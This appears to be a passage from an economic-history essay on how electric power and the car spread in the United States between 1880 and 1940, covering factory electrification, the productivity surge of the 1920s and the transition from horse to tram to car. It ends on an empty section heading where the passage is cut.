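# Lessons from the car and electrification for managing disruptive technological change

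## The car and electric power: what changed between 1880 and 1940

Between 1880 and 1940, electricity and the car changed how industrial societies powered their work and moved about. In 1880 people lit their homes with gas, oil or candles, ran their factories on steam and water power, and crossed their cities on foot or behind horses. By 1940 nearly four American homes in five had electric light, electric motors drove most of the country's factory machinery, and Americans had registered more than 27 million cars. The two changes were also connected. Electric trams replaced horse-drawn ones and were later displaced by the car, and electricity delivered by wire suited the assembly lines on which Ford built its cars.

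Economists and historians often return to both cases because the record is long and the outcomes are known. They ask why a clearly useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, and how much anyone can influence its course in the meantime. The United States is usually the main case because it adopted both technologies early and its officials kept extensive statistics, including counts of horsepower, dwellings, miles of track and licence plates.

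### Electric power

Commercial electricity supply began with lighting. In 1881 the English town of Godalming used a water-driven generator to light its main streets and, soon after, eight or ten households. The scheme did not pay, and the town went back to gas. London's Holborn Viaduct station opened in 1882 with 1,000 lamps. On 4 September 1882 Thomas Edison opened Pearl Street Station in New York's financial district, where customers and investors lived and worked close together. According to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the station had six 27-ton steam-driven dynamos (machines that turn motion into electric current) and served an area of one square mile. It had 59 customers, who were burning about 400 lamps after the first month. The station lost money at first, but it showed that the design worked, and by the end of 1883 Edison had licensed stations from Shamokin, Pennsylvania,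 to Milan and St Petersburg.

The Pearl Street station supplied direct current. At the voltages then in use, losses in the wires limited its reach to a few city blocks. Alternating current removed that limit because engineers could send it at high voltage, which reduced the losses. From 1896, generators at Niagara Falls supplied Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

Lamps burn at night, so a lighting company's machinery stood idle for most of the day. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of power in American factories, explains that the Edison company promoted electric motors because this idle machinery could serve daytime customers at little extra cost. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, brought out the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and three years later he electrified the street railway of Richmond, Virginia. Other cities soon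 copied it. According to federal census counts, about 16 per cent of American street-railway track was operated by electricity in 1890 and 97 per cent in 1902.

Factories took far longer to electrify. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, but Devine puts their total capacity in 1889 at little more than 15,000 horsepower, over a quarter of it in printing and publishing. That was roughly a quarter of one per cent of the 5.8 million horsepower that drove all factory machinery that year. Around 1900 steam engines still supplied about 80 per cent of the power for factory machinery. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929 motors made up 78 per cent of the total. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give similar figures for electricity's share, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

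These shares measure the capacity of the motors that factories had installed, not the work the motors did. Much of the steam power that had driven machinery directly was now used to generate electricity, and a factory could do this with its own steam engine. According to David and Wright, central stations outgrew these private plants only after 1914.

Homes were the last to get electricity. About 8 per cent of American dwellings used it in 1907 and 67 per cent in 1932, when well over 80 per cent of urban homes had it but only 11 per cent of farms. The 1940 census was the first to collect data on home lighting, and it recorded electric light in 78.7 per cent of dwellings. The Census Bureau's *Electric Lighting, Refrigeration Equipment, and Radio* puts the share at 94 per cent in 1950. More than a fifth of farm homes still had no electric light that year.

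Household lamps, the familiar emblem of electrification, accounted for a small part of the load. According to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, total American consumption rose thirtyfold, from 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 to 57 billion in 1920 and 182 billion in 1940. Homes used less than 6 per cent of the total in 1920 and about 13 per cent in 1940, while industry used around half in both years.

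### The car

Karl Benz patented a petrol-driven three-wheeler in Germany in 1886, and American workshops were building cars by the 1890s. For years, cars were luxuries for the rich. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 8,000 cars in 1900, or one for every 2,000 American households, based on household totals from Brower, Ruggles and Sutch's *Households, by farm-nonfarm residence*. In 1910 there were 458,000 cars, or one for every 44 households, and in 1920 there were 8.1 million, or one for every three.

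Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, in the middle of that climb, as a simple, sturdy car for people of ordinary means. Just before the First World War, the company brought the assembly line to maturity at its Highland Park plant. Registrations grew almost eighteenfold between 1910 and 1920 and nearly tripled by 1930, to 23 million. The ratios to households are averages and do not show the share of families with a car, because businesses owned cars too and some families had two. The early rows are less reliable because the agency compiled them mainly from state records and filled the gaps with "numerous estimates".

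Growth then stalled. Registrations fell from 23.1 million in 1929 to 20.7 million in 1933, recovered to 29.6 million in 1941, and dropped again during the war. The second wave of growth came after 1945, when registrations rose from 25.8 million to 40.3 million in five years and to 61.7 million by 1960. Cars were already widely owned before the war, but Americans added more of them between 1945 and 1960 than the country had in 1940.

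The table compares the four series. Where a series has no figure for a round year, the table gives the nearest available one and its date.

| Year | Street-railway track run by electricity | Factory drive capacity in electric motors | Homes with electricity | Registered cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1890 | 16% | 0.3% (1889) | – | – |
| 1900 | 97% (1902) | under 20% | – | 8,000 |
| 1910 | – | – | 8% (1907) | 458,000 |
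| 1920 | – | just over 50% (1919) | – | 8.1 million |
| 1930 | – | 78% (1929) | 67% (1932) | 23.0 million |
| 1940 | – | – | 79% | 27.5 million |
| 1950 | – | – | 94% | 40.3 million |

Electricity spread at different speeds in different sectors. Tram companies adopted it in little more than a decade. Factories took more than four decades, largely because, as David and Wright argue, owners would have lost money by scrapping steam-driven plant that still worked. Many farms still had no electricity a generation after the tram lines were electrified.

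### The vocabulary

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users, as distinct from its invention. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then level, which forecasters describe with an equation called the logistic curve. The distinction between invention and diffusion affects even how an era is dated. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) start the age of electricity in 1894, when electricity supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, rather than with Edison's lamp of 1879 or the Pearl Street power station. They end it around 1930, when adoption in factories levelled off. They acknowledge that the one per cent threshold is a convention. A historian studying farmhouses would choose later start and end dates.

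In a transition, a new way of meeting a need replaces an old one, along with the rules, skills and infrastructure around it. Between 1880 and 1940, for example, Americans changed the vehicles they used in cities, as well as what streets were for, who had the right of way on them, and who paid to surface them.

So much has to change together because people rarely use a technology on its own. They use a socio-technical system, meaning the technology plus the infrastructure, firms, laws, habits and repair trades that make it work. An electric lamp in 1882 was useless without a generating station, a cable under the street, a company to send the bill and an electrician who could wire a house safely. The Census Bureau estimates that only about 1,200 people worked as electricians in the United States in 1880. It counted 50,717 in 1900 and 212,964 in 1920.

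Complementary investment is the spending on buildings, skills or organisation that a new technology needs to yield more than a little. When American manufacturers built single-storey factories with a separate motor on each machine, the buildings and layout were complementary investments, and they cost much more than the motors.

The most disputed term is general purpose technology, which means a technology that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form, and Jovanovic and Rousseau sum up their tests as pervasiveness, improvement and "innovation spawning". Electricity does well on all three. People used it in trams, workshops and kitchens. It kept getting cheaper. American power stations cut the fuel they burned per kilowatt-hour by more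 than three-quarters between 1902 and 1932, and the price to households fell from about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour at Pearl Street to 5.6 cents by 1932. Electricity also prompted its users to invent things, including the redesigned factory.

Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw later proposed four criteria, which David and Wright consider the most carefully worked out. A general purpose technology must have:

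- plenty of room for improvement
- a broad range of uses
- a possible place in many different products and processes
- strong complementarities with other technologies, existing or still to come, so that each makes the other more valuable

The trouble is that the concept covers so much. Lipsey and his co-authors include the waterwheel, steam, electricity, internal combustion, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, as well as ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg has added chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that with lists this long the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggest treating some entries as branches of a deeper breakthrough. For example, they call Ford's assembly line a "tributary" of the electric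 dynamo.

Jovanovic and Rousseau go further and concede that most technologies have each of the three characteristics to some degree, so a general purpose technology cannot differ in kind from the rest. If that is right, the label alone predicts nothing, and researchers have to measure how widely a technology has spread and what its users have built around it. Electricity easily qualifies on those measures, but the car is more doubtful. Lipsey and his co-authors list both the motor vehicle and the internal combustion engine inside it, which looks like the double counting that bothers David and Wright. It is safer to call the car a very large transition in transport and leave open whether it was also a general purpose technology.

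### Three meanings of linear thinking

People who misjudge this kind of change are often accused of "linear thinking". The phrase covers three habits, and a person can have one without the others.

Straight-line extrapolation means expecting the coming years to add as much as the past ones did. A forecaster who in 1910 projected the previous decade's increase in American car registrations would have expected about 900,000 cars in 1920, a ninth of the true number. The same method in 1930 would have given 38 million for 1940, over ten million too many.

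One-for-one substitution means expecting a new device to replace an old one while everything around it stays the same. In the 1890s the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one of Devine's cases, put electric motors in its basement near the engines they replaced, belted them to the existing shafts, and ran 1,200 looms from a single motor.

The third habit is to think of change as a single chain from invention to effect. An account of this kind leaves out wages, finance and the law, and runs straight from Edison's power station to the factory motor, the modern factory and the prosperity of the 1920s.

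## Why factories waited forty years for the gains from electric motors

American manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883, but productivity in their factories surged only in the 1920s. Economic historians mostly attribute the delay to how much else owners had to change before a motor was worth much more to them than a steam engine. Most early buyers used motors to turn their existing shafts and belts, as the Ponemah mill did to power its looms.

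### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine traces four ways of getting power to factory machines, which overlapped for decades. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts even if this didn't suit the order of the work. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use. Engineers estimated that the shafting alone absorbed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting, and machine operators spent part of their day filling oilers and aligning belts.

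The earliest electric drive, like Ponemah's, changed only the source of the motion. A wire could bring in power from a distant waterfall or coal depot, which helped some mills. But the friction, the idle running and the layout stayed the same, and many owners would not have saved money. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users, because small steam engines wasted fuel. In large plants a big steam engine still cost less to run. Few factories still used this early form of electric drive by the end of the First World War, though one shoe factory in Maine kept it until 1962.

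Group drive came next. In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, invited bids to bring power across a canal from a river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske proposed large motors to turn the mill's line shafts. S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, instead proposed seventeen 65-horsepower motors, each driving its own group of machines from the ceiling. These motors would produce no sparks, which mattered in air full of lint. The owners accepted Paine's bid, although it was the most expensive. At General Electric's own works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each.

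With group drive, a manager could shut down one department while the others ran, and a broken shaft stopped only one group. Owners could put related machines together in one shop and build factories in new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with a single system of shafts. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance, because they no longer needed holes in the floors for belts. Within each group, however, the shaft still determined where the machines stood, and belts still slipped and spread greasy dust.

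Unit drive put a motor on each machine, which eliminated the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them later without disturbing the rest. They could also run overhead cranes where the shafts had been and bring portable tools to large workpieces. Lighting improved and machines held a steadier speed. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building. According to Benetti (2026), the new layouts also made it easier for employers to hire unskilled and immigrant workers.

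The machines were slower to change. Toolmakers had always designed them to take power from a pulley, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend.

### Small savings on coal, large gains in output

Owners who compared electricity with steam on fuel alone had little reason to hurry. By Devine's figures, energy usually made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the cost of a product, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. For a factory that spent 2 per cent of its costs on energy, a 25 per cent saving would have been worth:

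0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent of total cost

Even free power would have reduced production costs only slightly. Devine estimates that the whole cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, was probably about a twentieth of production cost.

A rise in output was worth far more. Suppose that the same floor, machines and workers turned out 25 per cent more goods. The cost of floor, machines and workers per unit would have fallen to:

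1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 of its former level, a cut of 20 per cent

Materials would have cost as much as before, so the effect on total cost depends on the industry. If floor space, machines and workers made up half of total cost, total cost would have fallen by 10 per cent, twenty times the saving on energy.

The 25 per cent figure is realistic for factories that reported success. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' accounts of electric driving and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent, or more, with the same space, machinery and workforce. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had needed several times the power. These estimates came from people who had already bought motors and were describing the results to other engineers. Owners who had gained little had less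 reason to report their results, so the average gain may have been smaller.

### Why owners held back

Electric drive spread slowly, even though manufacturers were reporting such gains in 1901. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Unit drive spread later still. Nobody collected national statistics on how factories distributed their power, but Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machines and the supply of electricity that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

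David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old plant that still worked. An invented example shows why a sensible owner might keep it. A steam-driven factory makes an article for $90 in running costs. A new electric factory could make it for $75, but the owner would also have to recover $20 per article for the building and machines. Although the new factory is more productive, the owner would lose $5 per article by switching, because the money spent on the old one can't be recovered either way. The calculation changes once the old factory wears out or needs expensive repairs.

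Electricity was also expensive. Power companies' rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, as they built larger stations and wider networks. Before then, a manufacturer who wanted electric drive often had to buy a generator and an engine to turn it. Factories bought the current for 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57 per cent in 1919. The change mattered most to small firms, many of which had rented shaft power along with floor space in large buildings and could not have afforded a power plant.

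Unit drive also required owners to spend more on motors. Each motor had to meet its own machine's heaviest load, while a group motor had to meet only the group's average load plus a safety margin. The separate motors often had five to seven times the total capacity of a group motor. Ten machines that each needed 5 horsepower at full load would have required 50 horsepower of separate motors, but perhaps only 7 to 10 horsepower from a shared one. Owners saved some money on shafting and could build lighter roofs, but unit drive usually still cost somewhat more to install. In 1926 F. H. Penney, a General Electric engineer, thought it was difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a factory.

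Old buildings cannot explain the whole delay, because American owners put up many new factories before 1919 and equipped them with group drive. The economist John Kendrick's estimates, which Devine reproduces, imply that the real capital stock in manufacturing more than tripled between 1899 and 1919. Expensive power, the price of motors and machines built for pulleys probably kept those owners from adopting unit drive. In the usual explanation, owners built few factories suited to unit drive until the 1920s. David and Wright argue that the favourable investment climate of that decade let firms build fully electrified plants, often on one storey. Kendrick's estimates imply that the capital stock grew by only 8 per cent in the 1920s, but net figures leave out the replacement of worn-out plant, and unit drive itself reduced the capital a factory needed.

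Owners also had to learn what to do with the motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Its sales department, under Sarah Sheridan, offered higher productivity as part of the service. Devine stresses that buying a motor did not automatically bring these gains.

### The surge of the 1920s

Between 1919 and 1929, by Kendrick's estimates, American manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by 8 per cent. Economists summarise such changes as total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. To find its growth rate, they subtract the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income:

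productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, use a capital share of 23 per cent for manufacturing in this decade. With that share and Kendrick's estimates as annual rates, the sum is:

4.94 − (0.77 × −0.50) − (0.23 × 0.74) = 5.2 per cent a year

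For about three decades before 1919, according to David and Wright, the rate had been below 1 per cent.

The surge coincided with the spread of unit drive. For thirty years, factories' total capacity for driving machinery had grown roughly in step with their capital, but between 1919 and 1929 it rose by more than a third relative to capital. Unit drive would have caused such a rise because it needed much more motor capacity, although factories were also getting rid of their own generating equipment.

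The same fact makes the electric share harder to interpret, because a factory that moved from group to unit drive added to the national total of electric horsepower without electrifying any more work. But steam and other non-electric drive did shrink, from about 13.8 million horsepower in 1919 to 9.5 million in 1929.

### Paul David's explanation

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for the delay in 1990, while trying to solve a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the 1990 paper, David replied that people in 1900 might well have said the same of electric dynamos.

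David first points out that motors drove so little machinery in 1900 that even large gains in the factories that had them would barely have raised average national productivity. Owners were slow to switch because so much of their steam-driven plant was still serviceable, and many who did buy motors attached them to the old shafts and so missed the gains from reorganising the work. Conventional statistics also measured some of the early benefits poorly. Productivity could surge only once enough firms had new plants, cheap power and managers who knew how to use both.

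David (2000) warns in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that changes on this scale typically take decades and are not guaranteed to pay off. Firms may spend heavily on ways of working that they later abandon.

If this explanation is right, productivity should have risen in most industries at about the same time, and factories should have saved capital as well as labour. David and Wright find both. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries between 1909–19 and 1919–29. The exception was transport equipment, which had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 groups they examined between 1899 and 1909, then fell in 15 of them during the 1920s. It tended to fall further in industries that electrified more.

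The reports from 1901 allow a rough estimate of the effect. If every American factory had converted to unit drive during the 1920s and produced 25 per cent more from the same inputs, productivity would have risen by about 2.2 per cent a year, less than half the recorded rate. The real contribution of conversion would have been smaller, since some factories converted before 1919 and others still had not by 1929. Factories designed around motors may have gained more than those Crocker described, but motors and better layouts are unlikely to account for the whole surge.

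### Wages, immigration and the British comparison

David and Wright reach a similar view by a different argument. They attribute the surge to the combination of two largely separate developments, electrification and a change in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this immigration, and Congress then restricted it by law in the early 1920s. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left their jobs.

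David and Wright find that industries that did well on output per hour also tended to do well on output per unit of capital. More expensive labour gives firms a reason to replace workers with machines, but that alone would have raised output per hour most in the industries where output per unit of capital did worst. David and Wright conclude that electrification and the new labour practices reinforced each other. For example, a fault or a careless worker could disrupt a closely linked electrified plant, so reliable long-term employees were more valuable to its owner.

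Britain electrified its factories later than the United States. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Productivity grew faster in 1929–37 than in 1924–29. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power.

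The timing supports the idea that electrification saved capital wherever it spread. But the British gain was much smaller than the American one, even though real hourly wages had jumped in both countries between 1913 and 1924. So neither electric power nor higher wages could have been enough to produce a surge as large as America's. David and Wright suggest that American employers had more experience of managing with expensive labour and could hire many more high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily. Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, which makes it hard to isolate any one cause.

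### How much of the growth was electrical?

Bakker and colleagues recalculated the American productivity figures for 38 industries. Kendrick had largely ignored the rise in schooling among workers in the same occupation, so his earlier estimates counted some of its effect as productivity. Correcting this lowers the estimates, but they still show a surge in manufacturing.

| Period | Manufacturing, productivity growth per year | Whole private economy, productivity growth per year |
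| --- | --- | --- |
| 1899–1909 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 1909–1919 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1919–1929 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.3% | 1.9% |

The growth of the 1920s was also broad within manufacturing. All 19 industries in the estimates had growth of at least 2 per cent a year, from 2.1 per cent in lumber to 7.8 per cent in petroleum and coal products. Growth was less even outside manufacturing, which supplied roughly three-quarters of the productivity growth in the private economy.

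To estimate electricity's part in this, Bakker and colleagues adapted a statistical test that David had used. For each of the 19 industries, they compared the growth of electric motor capacity per hour worked in the 1920s with how much productivity growth had accelerated since 1899–1919. Where motor capacity grew one percentage point a year faster, productivity growth accelerated by about 0.19 points more. Differences in the growth of motor capacity accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in acceleration between industries. The equation also implies that productivity growth would still have accelerated by 2.4 points in an industry with no growth in motor capacity per hour. When they repeated the test for the 1930s, the relationship disappeared.

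From these results they attribute 0.6 percentage points of manufacturing's 4.7 per cent annual growth to the wider benefits of electric motors. After adding the productivity growth of electrical manufacturers and power companies, they estimate that electricity contributed about 14 per cent of growth across the private economy in the 1920s. They attribute most of the rest to many smaller improvements, and to American conditions that favoured them, such as strong competition, good schooling and a readiness to scrap old machinery.

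A test on 19 industries cannot be precise, and Bakker and colleagues advise caution about this part of their work. The two teams also disagree partly because they assign credit differently. David and Wright treat the assembly line, automated materials handling and continuous chemical processing as offshoots of electrification. Bakker and colleagues credit the direct productivity growth of vehicle makers, 7.6 per cent a year in the 1920s, to the internal combustion engine. Yet Ford's Highland Park plant ran on a mixture of group and unit drive, and electric motors helped make the assembly line practical. Comparing motor capacity across industries cannot show how to divide the credit between the two.

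The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the most technologically progressive years of the twentieth century came later, from 1929 to 1941, when productivity in the private economy outside farming grew by 2.31 per cent a year. He later raised the figure to 2.78 per cent, arguing that the economy still had idle capacity in 1941. Bakker and colleagues reject that adjustment. They argue that government relief workers should count as employed, which lowers unemployment in 1941 from Field's 9.9 per cent to about 6 per cent. They estimate that productivity in the whole private economy grew more slowly in 1929–41 than in 1948–60 or 1960–73.

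Even on their figures, however, the economy as a whole did better in the 1930s than in the 1920s. Much of the later growth came from outside manufacturing, and wholesale and retail trade alone supplied 27 per cent of it. Field's case therefore weakens the claim that factory electrification drove American growth between the wars, but the factory surge still came in the 1920s.

### What happened in the factories that electrified

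National figures cannot show whether factories that installed motors had to wait for the benefits. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) used records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

Comparisons of this kind can mislead if better-run firms tend to electrify first. To address this problem, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used American data from 1890 to 1940 on each industry in each county. They looked at how much energy an industry had used before electrification and how close the county was to an early hydroelectric plant. An energy-intensive industry near such a plant had the most to gain from electricity. If it improved more than the same industry elsewhere and more than less energy-intensive industries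 nearby, electricity is a likely cause.

Fiszbein and colleagues found that output per worker rose quickly after electrification and stayed higher, which they present as a challenge to the established view that the gains were delayed. Cheaper energy explains part of the gain, but firms also invested in more capital per worker and reorganised production fairly soon after electrifying. Some of the gain in output per worker reflects that extra capital and would not appear in total factor productivity. The study compares places and industries, so it does not measure how much electricity added to national growth.

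Factories that adopted electric motors could gain quickly even while national productivity rose slowly. In 1899 motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. If the factories that had them produced 25 per cent more, national output would have been only about 1 per cent higher. This is consistent with David's account of slow diffusion and with Devine's finding that reorganisation was worth more than the saving on coal. There is much weaker evidence that a typical factory bought motors and then waited decades for a return. The forty years run from the first motors to a visible jump in national productivity, and for most of that time most factories had not electrified.

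The way a factory used its motors may also have mattered. Printing and textiles were among the first industries to electrify. Bakker and colleagues estimate that between 1899 and 1909 productivity grew by 3.7 per cent a year in printing and publishing, the fastest rate in manufacturing, but by 0.7 per cent in textiles, no better than the average. Textile mills had often used their first large motors to turn the old shafts. The industries also differed in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect from Devine's account.

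## From horse to tram to car: how one transport system replaced another

A factory owner could decide alone to replace steam with electric motors, but city transport had no single owner and involved tram companies, carriage makers, stable keepers, councils and passengers. The change from horse to car took about seventy years and passed through two other vehicles, the electric tram and the bicycle. The horse lost most of its passenger traffic in cities to the tram, which later lost it to the car. In 1890 horses still pulled the trams on about 70 per cent of American street railways. By 1902, when cars were still rare, electric trams ran on 97 per cent of the track.

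In a 2005 study, the Dutch innovation scholar Frank Geels traced how American transport moved from horses to trams to cars between 1860 and 1930. He used the case to develop the multi-level perspective, a general account of transitions. *Understanding Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach in research on how societies change their energy, transport and food systems.

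### Niche, regime and landscape

Geels separates three levels. A niche is a small market or protected setting where a new technology survives before it can compete generally. The regime is the established way of meeting a need, in particular the rules that hold it together. *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) includes in these rules laws, technical standards, shared expectations about behaviour, and habits of thought that keep engineers looking for familiar kinds of solutions. For horse-drawn transport, the rules would have included cab licences, the custom of using streets for trade and play, and a tram company's knowledge of how to feed and stable its animals. The landscape consists of wider conditions, such as population growth, wars and broad changes in taste, that people in the niche and the regime cannot influence in the short run.

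Regimes are hard to displace because of lock-in, which means that earlier choices make it difficult to switch even to a better alternative. Firms have invested in equipment for the existing system, officials have written regulations around it, and users have arranged their lives to suit it. In Geels's account, a transition happens when a niche technology improves and gains powerful supporters while changes in the landscape put the regime under strain. Firms and users then become more willing to try something else, so the new technology can enter the main market.

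The timing of the strain matters, because an opening may close again if no alternative is ready. Geels and Schot suggest four signs of readiness:

- makers have settled on a dominant design
- powerful organisations support it
- its price and performance have improved, and people expect further improvement
- it has won more than 5 per cent of the market

In 1890, electric trams ran on 16 per cent of street-railway track, so they easily passed the last of these tests. The American car industry hardly existed at the time.

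### Four periods, 1860 to 1930

Geels divides the American case into four periods. In the first, until about the mid-1880s, most city people walked, and those who could afford the fare rode in horse-drawn omnibuses and trams. Cities were spreading over distances that horses struggled to cover, and hygiene campaigners made people less willing to tolerate dung in the streets. Tram companies kept stables of thousands of horses and complained about the expense. Some tried other sources of power, and by 1890 steam powered 14 per cent of street railways.

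Electric trams and bicycles dominated the second period, which lasted until the early 1900s. After Sprague electrified Richmond's trams in 1888, the horse-tram companies themselves adopted the new system, which let them keep their routes and passengers and get rid of the stables. Electricity companies supported them. This may help explain why trams electrified so much faster than factories. A steam engine could run for decades, but a tram horse lasted only a few years, so a company that stopped buying horses soon had little old capital left to protect.

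The "safety" bicycle of 1885, with two wheels of equal size, became popular in the same years, especially for touring the countryside. Geels argues that trams and bicycles prepared the way for the car. Trams got people used to fast mechanical vehicles in streets where neighbours had talked and children had played. They also let families live farther from work and travel for pleasure in the evenings and at weekends. Cyclists campaigned for smoother roads and learned to enjoy going where they liked without a timetable. By the time cars became affordable, many cities had better road surfaces and many people regularly travelled for pleasure.

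This part of the argument is plausible but hard to test. Nearly every large American city had electric trams before it had many cars, so we can't observe how people in a similar city would have responded to the car if they had known only horses.

In the third period, up to about 1914, the gasoline car pulled ahead of its rivals and began to replace private carriages. The Model T of 1908 gave other makers a standard design to work from. Ford then concentrated on producing it more cheaply and cut the price from $850 in 1908 to $360 in 1916.

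The car and the tram became direct competitors only in the fourth period, between 1914 and 1930. According to Geels and Schot, tram ridership began to decline in the mid-1920s, for political and cultural reasons as well as economic ones. By then a powerful road lobby supported the car, and businesses such as roadside restaurants had begun to depend on it.

### Three engines and their uses

American buyers in 1900 could choose between electric, steam and gasoline cars. Geels and Schot give the annual sales of each type, from which market shares can be calculated.

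| Engine | Sales in 1900 | Share | Sales in 1905 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric | 1,575 | 38% | 1,425 | 7% |
| Steam | 1,681 | 40% | 1,568 | 7% |
| Gasoline | 936 | 22% | 18,699 | 86% |
| Total | 4,192 | 100% | 21,692 | 100% |

Sales of gasoline cars rose twentyfold in five years, while sales of electric and steam cars fell by less than a tenth. Electric and steam cars lost market share because almost all the additional sales went to gasoline cars.

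People used the three kinds of car for different purposes. Electric cars served as taxis and as luxury carriages for "promenading", or driving through parks and along boulevards to see and be seen. They were quiet and clean, and they started at once. Gasoline cars were noisy and smelly, and drivers had to start them with a hand crank, but they did well in races and on long country tours. Steam cars appealed mainly to enthusiasts and had no clear use. A promenade needed only a few miles of good road near home. Touring had far more room to grow, and Geels and Schot consider its popularity the main reason gasoline cars pulled ahead.

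A touring driver also needed fuel along the way. Country stores already sold petroleum products for lamps and stoves, and a shopkeeper could stock gasoline in cans without waiting for a supply network. Refilling a tank took minutes, while an electric car took several hours to recharge, and few farms had electricity even in the early 1930s. Gasoline cars were also easier to repair outside the cities. Some farmers already ran small gasoline engines to pump water or saw wood, and blacksmiths and bicycle mechanics could learn to mend a simple car, but few people there knew how to look after a large battery.

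Gasoline cars already had 86 per cent of sales in 1905, before the Model T or the electric starter, so neither can explain how they took the lead, though some accounts credit the starter. Cadillac fitted the starter to its 1912 models, freeing drivers from the hand crank, which was tiring to turn and could break an arm if the engine kicked back. This removed one of the last advantages of the electric car at a time when Ford was also making gasoline cars much cheaper.

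### Chance, touring or bad management

The economist Richard Nelson has suggested that gasoline's success owed much to chance. On this view, none of the three engines was clearly the best in 1900, but one happened to get ahead and increasing returns made it dominant. Sorrell (2017), in *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions*, describes how this can happen even with an apparently inferior technology. As sales grow, makers spread their costs over more cars and learn to build them better, and other firms find it worthwhile to supply fuel and repairs. Later buyers then get cheaper and more convenient cars, which adds to the lead.

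Geels replies that the early lead was not an accident. Gasoline cars suited racing and touring, which appealed to a growing middle class with money, free time and a taste for excitement and outdoor sport. He does not deny that increasing returns helped later.

The sales figures support Geels on this point. In 1900 gasoline cars came third, with barely half the sales of either steam or electric cars. If increasing returns had simply magnified an early American lead, steam or electricity should have won. Something else must have moved gasoline from last to first before increasing returns could help it. A defender of Nelson could answer that French firms had been building gasoline cars since the early 1890s, and that American makers copied designs that were already improving. The lucky start would then have been in France, but that would not explain why American buyers changed their minds so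 quickly.

David Kirsch, a historian of the electric car, puts more emphasis on how companies did business than on engines. In the late 1890s the Electric Vehicle Company and its forerunner ran electric cabs in New York, selling rides instead of cars and changing the heavy batteries at a central depot. This spared customers much of the trouble of charging and maintaining their own cars. The company expanded quickly, ran into trouble and eventually failed. Kirsch thinks that better-managed services of this kind might have led to a dual system, with electric vehicles in the cities and gasoline cars for touring and the countryside.

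Gijs Mom gives more weight to what early motorists enjoyed. Many of them wanted speed, distance and a machine to tinker with, so the gasoline car's unreliability was part of its appeal. Later buyers wanted comfort, and makers of gasoline cars provided it by adopting features associated with electric cars, including closed bodies and a battery and motor to start the engine. If Mom is right, better batteries alone would not have saved the electric car in its early years.

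### What earlier power lines might have changed

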